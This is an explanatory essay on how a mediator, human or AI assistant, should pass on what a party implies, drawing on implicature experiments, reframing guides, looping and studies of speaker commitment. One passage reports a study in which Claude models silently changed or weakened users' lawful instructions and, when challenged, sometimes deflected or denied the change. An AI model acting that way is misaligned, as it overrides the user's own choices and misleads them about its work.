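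People might also avoid box 25 because they assume that game shows don't give money away so easily. The other participants therefore played a version in which the host warned of slime instead of promising money. The earlier contestant had opened box 20 and been slimed, so participants who took the warning to mean "not both" should have thought box 25 was safe. A second experiment, with 203 new participants, put the same information in a presupposition by having the host say that previous contestants "were unaware that there is money in box 20 or box 25".

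| Hint | Game | Acted on "not both" after "or" | Same choice after "or both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | Money | 74% | 36% |
| Stated directly | Slime | 74% | 24% |
| Presupposed | Money | 73% | 30% |
| Presupposed | Slime | 61% | 20% |

Participants drew an implicature even though they knew the host was withholding information. But the choices were imaginary, and the researchers discarded a second version of the game, played with a die, because of an error in the materials. The host also had no reason to mislead anyone, but a person in a dispute may.

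Marty and colleagues explain the results by separating what a speaker believes from what the speaker is willing to share. When a speaker doesn't make a stronger statement, the hearer learns only that the speaker doesn't believe it, isn't willing to say it, or both. In ordinary conversation people assume the speaker is willing, so they conclude that the speaker doesn't believe it. The host isn't willing to reveal the winning box, so the host's silence doesn't suggest ignorance. But the host could reveal that the money isn't in both boxes without giving away its location, so contestants can still infer that it isn't in both.

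For the buyer, the stronger statement would be "I'll keep my review up even if you pay me." The buyer may have left this unsaid because it isn't true. But a buyer who planned to take the money and leave the review up would also keep quiet, since admitting the plan would remove the seller's reason to pay. The seller should be equally careful about inferring the buyer's limits from the list of demands, because the buyer first asked for a partial refund but later agreed to return the jersey for a full one.

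### What weaker wording looks like

Defenders of the second view can reply that when people cooperate less, mediators should report their implications more cautiously. Even if the buyer was bluffing, the buyer implied that the review was negotiable. The mediator can report that implication without vouching for the buyer's intentions.

| What the mediator tells the seller | What it attributes to the buyer |
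|---|---|
| "The buyer will remove the review for a refund." | A promise the buyer didn't make |
| "The buyer would remove the review if compensated." | The full implicature, stated as a fact |
| "The buyer seems open to removing the review if compensated." | The implicature, marked as an interpretation |
| "The buyer hasn't ruled out removing the review." | Only that the refusal isn't absolute |

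The third wording suits this dispute best. A complete relay might read: "The buyer won't remove their review without compensation, but seems open to removing it if compensated. They want a partial refund, an apology and the removal of your review, which they call false. They haven't said that a refund alone would be enough." Without the last sentence, the seller might infer that a refund alone would be enough.

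This wording also leaves the buyer some room to say that the mediator misunderstood, though less than the original hint did. The mediator should hedge only what the buyer implied. The buyer plainly refused to remove the review for nothing, and "The buyer seems reluctant to remove the review for free" would make that refusal sound negotiable.

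## Third view: restate the position by its interests or in its strongest form

On the third view, a mediator may deliberately improve on what a person meant. To calm a dispute, mediators reframe a hostile position, restating it in milder terms, usually as an interest or a need. When a person has put a good case badly, they can steelman it, which means stating it in its strongest form.

The argument for restating a position this way is that people in a dispute are often angry, and some explain themselves badly. A mediator who passes on exactly what they meant also passes on the insults and weak arguments. The other side may then respond to those and never address the reasonable complaint behind them.

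### Positions and interests

*Getting to Yes* (1981), a negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury, popularized the distinction between positions and interests. A position is what someone says they want, and an interest is their reason for wanting it. The University of Utah's *Interests vs Positions Handout* (2021) gives the standard example, in which a man finds his two children fighting over the last orange. In the usual telling, one child wants to eat the fruit and the other needs only the peel, for baking. The father can't satisfy both positions, because each child demands the whole orange, but he can fully satisfy both interests.

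The jersey dispute shows what people can lose by arguing over positions. A full refund alone would have earned the buyer 57 points, almost as many as the 57.5 for getting all three demands. A mediator who considered the buyer's interests, not just the demands, could have suggested a bigger refund in place of the apology and the removal of the seller's review. The seller did offer a full refund, but the talks failed with the reviews and apologies unresolved.

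The Utah handout recommends that mediators find out a person's interests by asking questions such as "Why is that important to you?" and "What would that solution accomplish?" The answers are then the person's own statements. A mediator who infers an interest without asking is guessing, and even a correct guess, such as that the buyer cares most about the refund, can weaken the person's bargaining position if the other side hears it.

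### Reframing in five steps

OCDR's *Reframing to Resolve Conflict*, a guide from Minnesota's Office of Collaboration and Dispute Resolution, defines reframing as restating what someone said to make it less provocative and more productive. The guide, last updated in May 2026, gives five steps:

1. Listen well.
2. Identify the person's interests, needs and concerns.
3. Identify the words and phrases that are extreme or polarizing.
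4. Paraphrase the statement with more constructive language in place of those words, while staying true to the person's needs and interests.
5. Keep trying different versions until the person says you got it right.

In one of the guide's examples, an employee can't believe what Amy and Juan are getting away with. The employee follows the rules carefully, while those two apparently don't even know them. A mediator who listens for the underlying concern will hear that the employee cares about rules and resents people who ignore them. The guide's reframed version leaves out the names and the sneer, which are the polarizing parts. In it, the employee is concerned that "a few employees aren't following the rules", and following them is important to the employee. The mediator then guesses that this is about fairness and asks, "Am I getting it right?"

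The employee would probably recognize this version, and the mediator presents the one real addition, fairness, as a guess. The reframing in another of the guide's examples leaves out more. An employee complains that the organization totally lacks direction, that nobody wants to do anything about it and that its leadership is "seriously lackluster". The mediator reframes this as a belief that clear direction is important and a concern that other people may share, which drops the criticism of the leaders. An employee who hears this version can restate the criticism, but if the mediator relayed it to the leaders, they would not learn that the employee blames them.

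OCDR warns against glossing over real concerns and against changing someone's intent to get a certain outcome, but some of its tips make both mistakes more likely. It advises mediators to talk about the future instead of the past, to talk about behavior instead of character, and to move away from "non-negotiables like values, attitudes, or feelings". This is sensible advice for reaching a settlement, but some people's complaint is about the past, or about a value they won't compromise on.

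### A worry in place of an accusation

Solutions Journalism Network's *How to Loop* teaches reporters a technique from conflict mediation called looping, in which the listener restates what a speaker meant and asks whether that is right. In its example, the speaker says immigrants are more likely to be criminals. The reporter restates this as a worry about the speaker's "safety & well-being" if people who are violent or need financial help enter the US.

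| What the speaker said | What the restatement has | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are more likely to be criminals | Nothing | Dropped |
| They enter the country illegally | People enter the country | Entry kept, illegality dropped |
| They take advantage of "us" by taking jobs or using welfare | Some may need financial help | Jobs and bad motive dropped, welfare use softened to need |
| Many have violent criminal histories | Some may be violent | A claim about many people becomes a possibility |
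| Nothing about the speaker's own feelings | The speaker is worried about their safety and well-being | Added |

The restatement replaces the speaker's claims about immigrants with a statement about the speaker. Almost anyone would worry if violent people entered their country, including someone who thinks immigrants commit fewer crimes than other people. An immigrant who heard only the restatement could agree with all of it without learning what the speaker had said about immigrants, and so couldn't dispute the claim about crime.

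So the other side has heard a concern that may lie behind the speaker's position, not the position itself. The speaker may not even have that concern. They might feel safe but object to people breaking the law, or they might have lost a job and blame immigrants for it.

This does less harm in the guide's own setting, because the reporter says it to the speaker, who can disagree. A mediator relaying the speaker's view to someone else could report the claim first and then the worry: "They say that immigrants are more likely to be criminals and that many have violent histories. They may be worried about their own safety." The listener can then respond to the worry without being misled about the accusation.

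### What the principle of charity supports

The philosophical principle of charity seems to favor generous restatements. It is the principle that interpreters should prefer readings on which a speaker is rational and mostly right. Neil Wilson, who named it in the late 1950s, imagined a man called Charles who makes five statements about "Caesar", including that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and was married to Boadicea. Wilson takes Charles to mean the person who makes the most of these statements true. That person is Julius Caesar, though he never married Boadicea.

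W. V. Quine applied the principle of charity to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). He argued that if a translation has people asserting obvious absurdities, the translator has probably made a mistake. Donald Davidson thought that interpreters must be charitable, because they can't work out what someone's words mean, or identify a disagreement, without assuming that the person is right about most ordinary things.

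This kind of charity helps a mediator find out what a person is saying, for instance that the buyer's "can't" is a refusal. But it doesn't correct the speaker's mistakes. Once Wilson has decided whom Charles means, Charles is still wrong about the marriage to Boadicea, and an accurate report of his views would include it.

In the looping example, what the speaker meant by "more likely to be criminals" is clear enough, and the restatement replaces it with something easier to accept. Quine and Davidson's arguments are about how to understand people, so they don't support replacing a claim that the listener has already understood.

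### Restating a view so well that its owner approves

In debate, charity usually means answering the best version of an opponent's argument. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport set out principles for this in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). He asked each debater to state the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction, an idea he borrowed from the psychologist Carl Rogers. The debater should then look for the circumstances in which that position would be valid, and assume that they share many strengths and faults with the opponent.

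The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized a version of these rules in 2013. The Marginalian (2014) quotes the first, which is to re-express a position so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." Before criticizing, the critic should also list any points of agreement and then anything they have learned from the other person.

Dennett recommended the rules as a remedy for caricature, and it is hard to attack a straw man when you have to earn your opponent's thanks. Fairness gives a mediator another reason to follow them, because people who write well would otherwise have an advantage. Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord, "You can't just walk in, it's not right," which sounds like a grumble. A mediator who knows that the lease requires a day's notice can restate it as a complaint the landlord has to answer: "The tenant objects that you came in without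 the notice the lease requires."

But the tenant didn't mention the lease. They may not know about the notice clause, or may object to the visits even with notice. The landlord may promise to give notice in future and consider the matter closed, even if the tenant wanted the visits to stop. The landlord may also suspect that the tenant is preparing a legal claim.

Dennett's first rule allows additions like this one. If a person wishes they had thought of putting their position that way, the restatement differs from what they said. Their thanks show that they like the new version, but they might like it because it is better than what they had in mind.

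In a debate, restating a view in a stronger form than the person gave it matters little, because the debaters want to know whether the view is right, and a stronger version is a better test of it. In a dispute, the other side needs to know what this particular person believes and will accept. A relay is accurate if it matches what the person communicated, even when that conflicts with the facts or good reasoning because the person is mistaken, vindictive or prejudiced. A mediator who always picks the more reasonable version will therefore mostly err in the same direction, and each side will think the other is closer to agreement than it is. A seller deciding whether to make an offer or go to court could choose badly as a result.

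### The mediator's purpose

How a mediator reframes a statement also depends on what the mediator thinks the discussion is for. Jacobs and Aakhus (2002), in *What Mediators Do with Words*, analyzed 41 mediation sessions and identified three models of rational discussion that mediators used:

- **Critical discussion:** the parties disagree about what is true or right, and the mediator helps them test each other's reasoning.
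- **Bargaining:** the parties want different things, and the mediator looks for terms that both will accept.
- **Therapy:** the stated disagreement is a symptom of trouble in the relationship, and the mediator tries to bring that trouble into the open.

Bargaining dominated the sessions, and mediators rarely used the other two, according to *What Mediators Do With Words*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post about this research.

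The buyer's demand that the seller remove "your false review" could reach the seller in a form that suits any of the three.

| Model | What the mediator might tell the seller | What they would discuss next |
|---|---|---|
| Critical discussion | "The buyer says your review is false. What did you base it on?" | Whether the review is true |
| Bargaining | "The buyer wants your review removed. What would you want in return?" | The price of removing it |
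| Therapy | "The buyer seems hurt by what you wrote about them." | How the two have treated each other |

The buyer's message doesn't indicate which of these to use, so the mediator has to choose. Jacobs and Aakhus found that the mediator's model shapes both the substance and the outcome of a mediation, and that mediators who bargain or act as therapists deflect and discourage arguments. The bargaining version above does this by leaving out the word "false". If a mediator says that a reframing brings out what the buyer really wants, the seller should remember that it also reflects what the mediator is equipped to deal with.

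A custody case in *Argumentation In The Context Of Mediation Activity* (2010) shows how a mediator can restate a position by its interests without inventing anything. The mother, Loretta, suggested that her ex-husband wanted their daughter Alison to live with him so that he could avoid paying child support. He accused her of not visiting Alison for a year and a half. After several more accusations, Loretta said that she didn't want to argue, and added, "Whatever's best for Alison". The quarrel went on until the mediator asked Loretta whether she was talking about Alison's best interest.

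Loretta had said something very close to that. But the mediator picked her most conciliatory remark out of a long quarrel and left out her accusation about the child support. This may have been the quickest way to get back to planning for Alison. If the accusation was true, though, it had some bearing on where Alison should live.

### An apology that Jim didn't make

A reframing can also make a concession on a person's behalf. *Pragmatic Tactics in Mediation* (Fraser, 2007) describes a dispute over a racial remark that Jim had allegedly made to Sara in front of friends. Sara said she was angry about what he had said, "especially the way in which you said it". Jim replied that he hadn't meant anything by it and hadn't thought it would offend her. The mediator offered to summarize and told Jim he was "really saying you're sorry for the way you said this to Sara".

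Jim had made excuses, saying that he meant no harm and had not expected to cause offense. A person can say both without being sorry. The mediator turned these denials into an apology, which is a concession. This was also unfair to Sara, who had objected both to the remark and to the way Jim made it, because the apology covered only the way he made it. If she accepted it, she would have settled half of her complaint because of something Jim never said.

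The inference made Jim sound more considerate than he had been. It was also weaker than the inference that the buyer was making an offer. The buyer could expect the seller to hear an offer in "without compensation", but there is little sign that Jim expected Sara to hear an apology.

Some people would also object to a restatement that removes their anger. Phyllis Lassner, a women's studies professor, wrote in 1990 about teaching an argument method based on Rogers's ideas, which asks writers to describe both positions in neutral terms. Some of her students disliked it, and one said that women have a right to be angry. Anger can be part of a person's message because it shows the other side how serious the matter is to them. A mediator who reports that Sara "has some concerns about the way Jim spoke" understates to Jim how serious she thinks the matter is.

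*Divide to unite* (Greco and van Bijnen, 2018) shows that mediators sometimes make disagreements explicit, rather than smoothing them over, in order to make them manageable. Doing so uncovers the real issues and emphasizes that the conflict belongs to the parties. In another custody session from the 2010 paper, a father kept hinting that his ex-wife might not be "a fit mother or something", and the mediator asked him outright whether she was unfit. He said that she was fit when she was at home, but that she stayed out at night and left their son with her parents, which was a narrower complaint than he had hinted at. She denied it and the quarrel got worse, so being explicit has risks, but the mediator now knew what they disagreed about.

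### When the person can correct it

Defenders of this view can reply that the person is free to correct a bad restatement. The last of OCDR's five steps depends on this, since the mediator has to keep trying restatements until the person agrees. If Jim had answered, "Yes, I'm sorry," he would have apologized, and after that the mediator could truthfully have reported an apology.

The reply works well when the person hears the restatement before the other side does and can freely reject it. The reporter's restatement in the looping guide meets both conditions, because the speaker is talking only to the reporter and can say, "No, I mean they're criminals."

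It was harder for Jim to correct the mediator because Sara was listening. He would have had to say he wasn't sorry, which would have offended her again. People who reject a conciliatory restatement in front of the other side look more hostile than they did before the mediator spoke, so some will let it stand. People may also not notice that the mediator has changed their meaning. Fraser observes that mediators often reframe a summary in the direction they consider most productive, and have to do it carefully in case the parties recognize the reframing and reject it. Mediators who do this can't count on the parties to correct mistakes, because they are relying on them not to notice the change.

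Even an attentive speaker may approve a restatement that leaves out most of what they said. Someone who thinks immigrants are more likely to be criminals is probably worried about safety too, and can honestly answer "yes" to the reporter's question. In doing so, they confirm the worry but don't withdraw the claim about crime. The reporter would have to ask separately whether they still hold that claim.

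The reply fails completely if the person never sees the restatement, perhaps because they are absent or in another room. An AI assistant that softens the buyer's message to the seller without showing the buyer the new version completes only the first four of OCDR's steps.

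## Fourth view: pass on an inference only once the person has confirmed it

On the fourth view, mediators may infer anything about a person while trying to understand them, but may attribute to that person only what the person has accepted. A mediator who suspects that the buyer would trade the review for a refund should ask the buyer before telling the seller.

The best argument for this view is that people have authority over their own positions. Suppose a colleague is rightly sure that you would accept a job in Denver. You still haven't accepted it, and the employer can't hold you to your colleague's prediction. Similarly, when a mediator correctly guesses what the buyer would settle for, the buyer hasn't yet offered it.

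Asking also lets the mediator use inferences that would be unfair to report unchecked. The tenant who told a landlord "You can't just walk in" hadn't mentioned the lease. A mediator can tell the tenant that the lease requires a day's notice, and ask whether the objection is to the lack of notice or whether the tenant wants the visits to stop altogether. If the tenant adopts the point about notice, the mediator can give the landlord a stronger complaint that is still the tenant's own. Little harm is done if the tenant rejects it, because the landlord hasn't started to rely on it.

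### The loop of understanding

Looping, the technique in the reporters' guide, is central to the work of the mediators Gary Friedman and Jack Himmelstein. Friedman and Himmelstein (2006), in *Resolving Conflict Together*, argue that the people living with a dispute are in a better position to resolve it than any outsider, and should "own their conflict". The Center for Understanding in Conflict, which teaches their approach, divides the loop into four steps:

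1. Understand each party.
2. Express that understanding.
3. Ask the parties to confirm that they feel understood.
4. Receive that confirmation.

The Center calls the last step crucial because it "completes the loop". Until then, the mediator has only a guess.

One of Friedman's cases illustrates the loop. Charlene wrote a series of parenting books for BookPro, Rick's small publishing company. A larger publisher wanted the rest of the series, but Rick believed his contract entitled him to it. His lawyer, Rob, argued that the contract was clear, and added that this was fair because Rick had spent so much on marketing. Friedman restated the argument by saying that the wording of the contract would be enough to win, and that the marketing would only make a court more inclined to hold Charlene to it.

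"Not really," Rob said. Friedman asked what he was missing, and Rob explained that the spending was evidence of what the contract meant. Friedman tried again, and this time Rob said Friedman was right.

The mistake was reasonable, since Rob had brought up the marketing as a matter of fairness. A mediator who relied on the most natural reading of his words would have given the other side a weaker argument than Rob intended. Charlene's lawyer, Carl, also had to correct Friedman, who thought Carl was arguing that Rick had risked little. Carl wanted to show that Rick had spent too little to earn a court's sympathy.

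Rob and Carl were lawyers explaining arguments they had prepared, and neither would offend anyone by correcting the mediator, as Jim would have.

### What the mediator would ask the buyer

The buyer wrote, "I can't remove my review without compensation." The mediator infers that the buyer would remove the review if compensated, and could check by asking, "Do you mean that you'd remove your review if the seller compensated you? If so, what would the compensation have to include, and may I tell the seller?"

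| The buyer's answer | What the mediator may tell the seller |
|---|---|
| "Yes, for half my money back, an apology and the removal of their false review. You can tell them that." | "The buyer will remove their review if you refund half the price, apologize and remove your review, which they call false." |
| "No, I'd want to see an offer before deciding. Just tell them what I wrote." | "The buyer wrote that they can't remove their review without compensation. They want a partial refund, an apology and the removal of your review, which they call false." |

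The first relay contains a promise that the buyer made only after the mediator asked, so relaying it earlier would have misstated the buyer's position. The buyer has also explained what counts as compensation, which the mediator could not have worked out from the original sentence.

The second answer, that the buyer is undecided, is more awkward because the seller will probably still take the buyer's words as an offer. The mediator can't correct that impression without revealing what the buyer said in reply. The best course is to warn the buyer how the seller is likely to read the sentence and suggest adding "I'd want to see an offer first". If the buyer refuses, the mediator can pass on the original words but should not tell the seller that they amount to an offer.

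### A construction dispute

The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* (June 2026) describes a mediator who checked wording with the parties in a much larger case. A contractor claimed more than $34 million under three related highway contracts. The two sides had produced over 60,000 pages of documents, and their negotiations had been stuck for more than a year.

The mediator used AI to find factual claims that the two sides shared, the most valuable items in dispute and the points on which they were closer than they sounded. The mediator used these findings to write up to ten questions for each side, rather than to summarize what each side "really" thought. Each side could review and amend the questions before the other saw them, and both then replied in writing. They settled for $20 million after two days of mediation.

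Turning an inference into a question lets the party answer in their own words. The association also recommends letting parties confirm, correct or add to any list of issues that an AI drafts. But this example is a single success story from an organization that promotes mediation, with no comparison to a similar dispute in which the parties didn't review the questions. Both sides also had good reason to read every question carefully because millions of dollars were at stake, while two people arguing over a jersey might not bother.

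### Using an inference without reporting it

A mediator needs the buyer's permission to share an inference, as well as confirmation that it is correct. Suppose the mediator guesses that the buyer cares most about money, and the buyer privately agrees. The mediator can help the buyer by privately asking whether a full refund would make up for not getting an apology, which reveals nothing to the seller. But telling the seller that the buyer mainly wants the money weakens the buyer's bargaining position, even though the buyer has confirmed it.

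OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example that Loupia (2026) reports in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT must not mention the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. Knowing about it might help ChatGPT suggest a suitable restaurant, but the user should decide when to tell people at work.

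These uses are harder to keep separate when the mediator advises the other side. If a mediator suggests that the seller offer a full refund but no apology, the seller can guess why, even though the mediator hasn't said anything about the buyer's priorities.

The 2005 version of the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, the main American code, bars a mediator from passing on what they learned from someone in a private session, directly or indirectly, without that person's consent. The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted the standards and are now reviewing them in light of AI. The rule protects an admission the buyer makes in private, but it is less clear that it covers a mediator's guess based on messages the seller has already seen, so the fourth view is stricter than the code.

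The code also bases mediation on self-determination, meaning that each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. A mediator who invents a concession for the buyer makes one of those choices for them. It also keeps the seller from making an informed choice, because the seller is responding to an offer the buyer never made.

Friedman and Himmelstein avoid private sessions because, they argue, a mediator who meets the parties separately ends up with the fullest picture of the dispute and can use it to steer them. Meeting together prevents this, but people then have to correct the mediator in front of their opponent, which was Jim's difficulty. When the parties communicate in writing, a mediator can get some of the benefits of both approaches by first showing each person the draft that relays their position, then giving both sides the final text.

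### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI developers want their models to infer a good deal about what people mean. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 version, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding.

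OpenAI also limits what a model may do with its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, such as possible regret over sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. This is close to the argument for the fourth view, although the passage is about a model's own user, and a relay also affects the recipient.

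The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier does cover other people. A model may advise a user about a difficult conversation with a peer, but must never message the peer on its own initiative. By default, it should also not mislead third parties. The user can override this default with an explicit instruction, though doing so may break OpenAI's usage policies. A seller dealing with the buyer's assistant could therefore expect honesty but not be certain of it.

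Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or statements that are only technically true. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing the other side's interests. If Claude were acting for a buyer and told the seller about an offer the buyer hadn't made, it would fail the buyer and mislead the seller.

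Models don't reliably meet these standards. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested 15 models on 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms. A model passed if it wrote what the user asked for or clearly separated its suggested changes from the draft. Claude Opus 5.5 silently changed or weakened the instructions in 43% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, while the other 13 models averaged 6%.

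When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of these changes, it admitted substituting its own judgment in about three-quarters of cases, but in a fifth it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. A user would also have to notice a change before asking about it. An assistant should therefore show people the exact text before sending it, since someone who approves only a description may miss a change in the terms.

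### How much a "yes" is worth

The main weakness of this view is that people may agree to a restatement that is wrong. The sociologists John Heritage and Rod Watson, who studied restatements in conversation in the 1970s, showed that a restatement calls for a response and invites agreement. People can agree in one word but usually have to explain a disagreement. This is a particular risk with an upshot, a restatement that draws a conclusion from someone's words and often begins "So you're saying". If the mediator asks "So you're saying you'd take the review down for a refund?" and the buyer answers "I suppose so", the mediator has learned very little about whether the buyer would accept that deal.

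Even Rob, a lawyer who had no trouble disagreeing with the mediator, did not correct a mistake the first time he heard it. An earlier restatement by Friedman, like the one Rob later rejected, treated Rick's marketing as a separate argument about fairness. Rob answered "Yes" and went on to a different point. If Friedman had stopped there, he would have thought Rob had confirmed his understanding when it was wrong.

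People may be even more likely to accept an AI system's suggestions as their own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, who estimate from data what effect something has had. Each worked with an AI agent to analyze a policy and recommend whether to roll it out or discontinue it. At four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation, two options were defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favored.

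On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

These participants were making technical choices about someone else's policy, and the agent was arguing for its option. The buyer knows they want a refund, and an assistant is unlikely to talk them out of it. But the buyer may not have decided whether to take the review down. If an assistant suggests an answer, the buyer may adopt it and later believe they had intended it all along.

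A mediator can make a "yes" more informative by asking an open question first. "What happens to your review if the seller compensates you?" doesn't suggest an answer, whereas "So you'd take it down?" does. The Center for Understanding in Conflict's *Looping for Understanding CHEAT SHEET* advises treating anything short of "YES! Exactly!", such as a small nod, as a sign to try again.

This helps with people who agree out of politeness, but enthusiasm doesn't prove accuracy either. Leo answered "absolutely" when Nora called him a role model, though he had not described himself that way. Some people never sound enthusiastic. And a mediator who keeps rephrasing may get an emphatic answer from someone who just wants the questions to stop.

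The mediator should also ask what is missing, because a restatement can be accurate but incomplete, like the one about immigrants and safety. A correction is better evidence than a "yes", because it shows the person has compared the restatement with what they meant.

### When to ask

Confirmation takes time, and the Center for Understanding in Conflict warns that looping everything (restating each point and asking the speaker whether it is right) would be arduous and even patronizing. It recommends looping when there seems to be a misunderstanding, when people disagree, or when someone keeps repeating a point with feeling. Too many questions can also make the answers less reliable. OpenAI warned in its 2025 Model Spec that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything.

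A mediator should therefore save questions for inferences that the other side is likely to act on, especially offers, admissions and motives. It doesn't need to ask whether the buyer's "can't" means "won't". But one question was worth asking before summarizing the buyer's refusal as a promise, because that summary could have cost the buyer about half the value of a deal.

Asking also gives people a chance to disown something they plainly conveyed. The person who made the veiled threat to the shopkeeper will deny that it was one. If the mediator treats that denial as final, the shopkeeper may never learn of a danger they need to know about. People have authority over what they are offering or demanding, but they can't decide what their words meant to everyone else. The mediator can quote the remark, report the denial and add, as its own opinion, that the remark sounded like a threat.

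### Labels for what nobody can confirm

If a person is absent, dead or not answering, the mediator can label each statement it relays as quoted, confirmed or inferred. For example, the buyer may have confirmed that a refund alone isn't enough but not yet answered the question about the review.

| What the seller reads | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't remove my review without compensation." | Quoted | The buyer's message |
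| The buyer wants an apology and the removal of the seller's review as well as a refund. | Confirmed | The buyer approved this sentence for the seller |
| The buyer seems open to removing their review if they get all three. | Inferred | The mediator's interpretation of "without compensation" |

The seller can see which statements the buyer has approved and can ask about the one the buyer hasn't. Labels would have helped in the quarrel between Trevor-Roper and Taylor too. If Trevor-Roper had written that he inferred from several passages that Taylor favored conceding Hitler's demands, Taylor could still have called the inference wrong, but readers would have known it was Trevor-Roper's conclusion and could have asked which passages it came from.

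A statement can be unfair to pass on even when the mediator labels it accurately. A quotation can mislead if the mediator leaves out the sentence after it, and a confirmed statement can be unreliable if the mediator asked a poor question. A seller who reads "Inferred: the buyer mainly wants the money" has almost as much reason to withhold the apology as one who hears it stated as fact. When a person can't be consulted, the mediator should include an inference only if the other side would misunderstand the position without it, and should usually leave out guesses about motives.

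## Are people held to what they imply?

When a mediator spells out the buyer's hint, the harm depends partly on how firmly the seller would have held the buyer to the hint alone. Spelling it out changes little if listeners take hints as seriously as statements, but otherwise the buyer ends up answering for more than they chose to say. Experiments on whether listeners treat hints and statements alike have given mixed results.

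### Hints that turn out to be false

In *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) measured commitment by the consequences a speaker faces for being wrong. In one of their stories, the participant is a supervisor who finds the projector missing from a conference room and emails the team to ask why. Adam replies that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe replies only, "Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday." Both replies mislead the supervisor, because somebody had misplaced the projector and Louis had used a different one.

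The participant then chooses one of the two speakers for a demeaning project, which measures punishment, and one to ask for advice about kindergartens, which measures trust. The first experiment used four such stories. Its main analysis covered 160 people, who each compared one pair of speakers.

| Speakers compared | Given the demeaning project | Asked for advice |
|---|---|---|
| One stated it, one implied it | 63% stated, 37% implied | 27% stated, 73% implied |
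| One presupposed it, one implied it | About half each | 23% presupposed, 77% implied |
| One stated it, one presupposed it | About half each | 42% stated, 58% presupposed |

Only the preference for asking the implying speaker for advice was statistically significant. A repeat with 50 people gave a similar result. In it, 70% trusted the speaker who had implied the falsehood, but people split evenly on which speaker to punish. Two further experiments found no difference between stating and presupposing. By this measure, "your false review" commits the buyer as firmly as "your review is false."

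The remaining participants compared a confident speaker with one who said "I think" and "I'm not sure". When both turned out to be wrong, 84% trusted the unsure speaker and 73% punished the confident one. A mediator who drops a person's "I think" may therefore harm them at least as much as one who turns their hint into a statement.

These percentages don't show how much trust a speaker loses. Participants had to pick one of two people, so a slight preference that most of them shared would look the same as a strong one.

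Many participants also didn't accept that the speaker had implied anything. Of the 210 who read an implying speaker in the first experiment, 130 answered "No" or "I don't know" when asked whether the speaker had meant the false message. The researchers left them out of the main analysis so that it covered only people who thought the implication was intended. Participants answered this question after learning that the message was false, which may have made them more doubtful. Even so, a mediator who finds a hint obvious shouldn't assume that everyone else does.

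### Gaps that listeners fill in

What a speaker says often includes details left to context. Hall and Mazzarella (2023), in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, tested whether people hold speakers less accountable for these details, as they do for hints. In one story, a manager asks whether a focus group would fit the deadline. One assistant replies, "You have enough time to organize a focus group," another says only, "You have time," and a third says, "A focus group is a good idea." The deadline turns out to be the next morning.

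Each participant again compared two speakers. About three-quarters trusted the assistant who had hinted over the one who had stated everything, and 69% trusted the one who had hinted over the one who had left a gap. Participants had no clear preference between the assistant who had stated everything and the one who had left a gap. A mediator can therefore probably fill in an obvious gap, such as what there is time for, without making the speaker responsible for more.

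A second study gave the speakers a motive to deceive. In one story, a manager wants to interview Marie for a promotion but doesn't know whether she has prepared, and the manager's assistants want someone else to get the job. One assistant falsely writes the complete sentence "Marie is ready for the interview", while another writes only "Marie is ready". Across the stories of this type, 79% of participants trusted the person who had told the complete lie.

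Hall and Mazzarella had not predicted this. They suggest that participants may have seen the shorter reply as an attempt to leave room for denial, which made it seem more deceitful. If so, vague wording can harm a speaker more than a plain falsehood once listeners suspect bad faith, as people in disputes often do.

### Promises that someone relies on

In *Commitment and communication* (2020), Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues argue that people are committed to what they mean, whether or not they say it. They tested this with stories about broken promises. In one, Thomas invites James to a potluck lunch and tells him that everybody brings something. James replies, "Sure, I'll be there!" and arrives without food.

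In a second version James also says, "I'll bring some food." In a third he says the same, but Thomas has made clear that there will be food for everyone, so nobody is relying on him. Each participant read one version and rated whether James owed an apology, whether they would rely on him in future and whether he had failed to live up to his promise.

The table compares explicit promises with less explicit ones when the hearer was relying on them.

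| Promise | Owes an apology | Unreliable in future | Broke a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying a loan or watering plants (255 people) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Bringing food or proofreading a thesis (294 people) | No clear difference | No clear difference | Explicit judged more harshly |
| Watching a laptop (153 people) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
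| Fetching umbrellas (157 people) | Explicit judged more harshly | No clear difference | Explicit judged more harshly |

Whether someone was relying on a promise usually mattered more than how it was worded. In every story except the one about the laptop, participants considered a speaker more reliable if nobody had been counting on the broken promise. The laptop result may reflect a weakness in the story. The presence of two friends at the table was supposed to make the promise unimportant, but neither friend had agreed to watch the laptop.

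Wording still affected whether people said a promise had been broken. In the umbrella story, participants were more likely to say the speaker had broken a promise when it was explicit but nobody needed it than when it was implied and somebody needed it.

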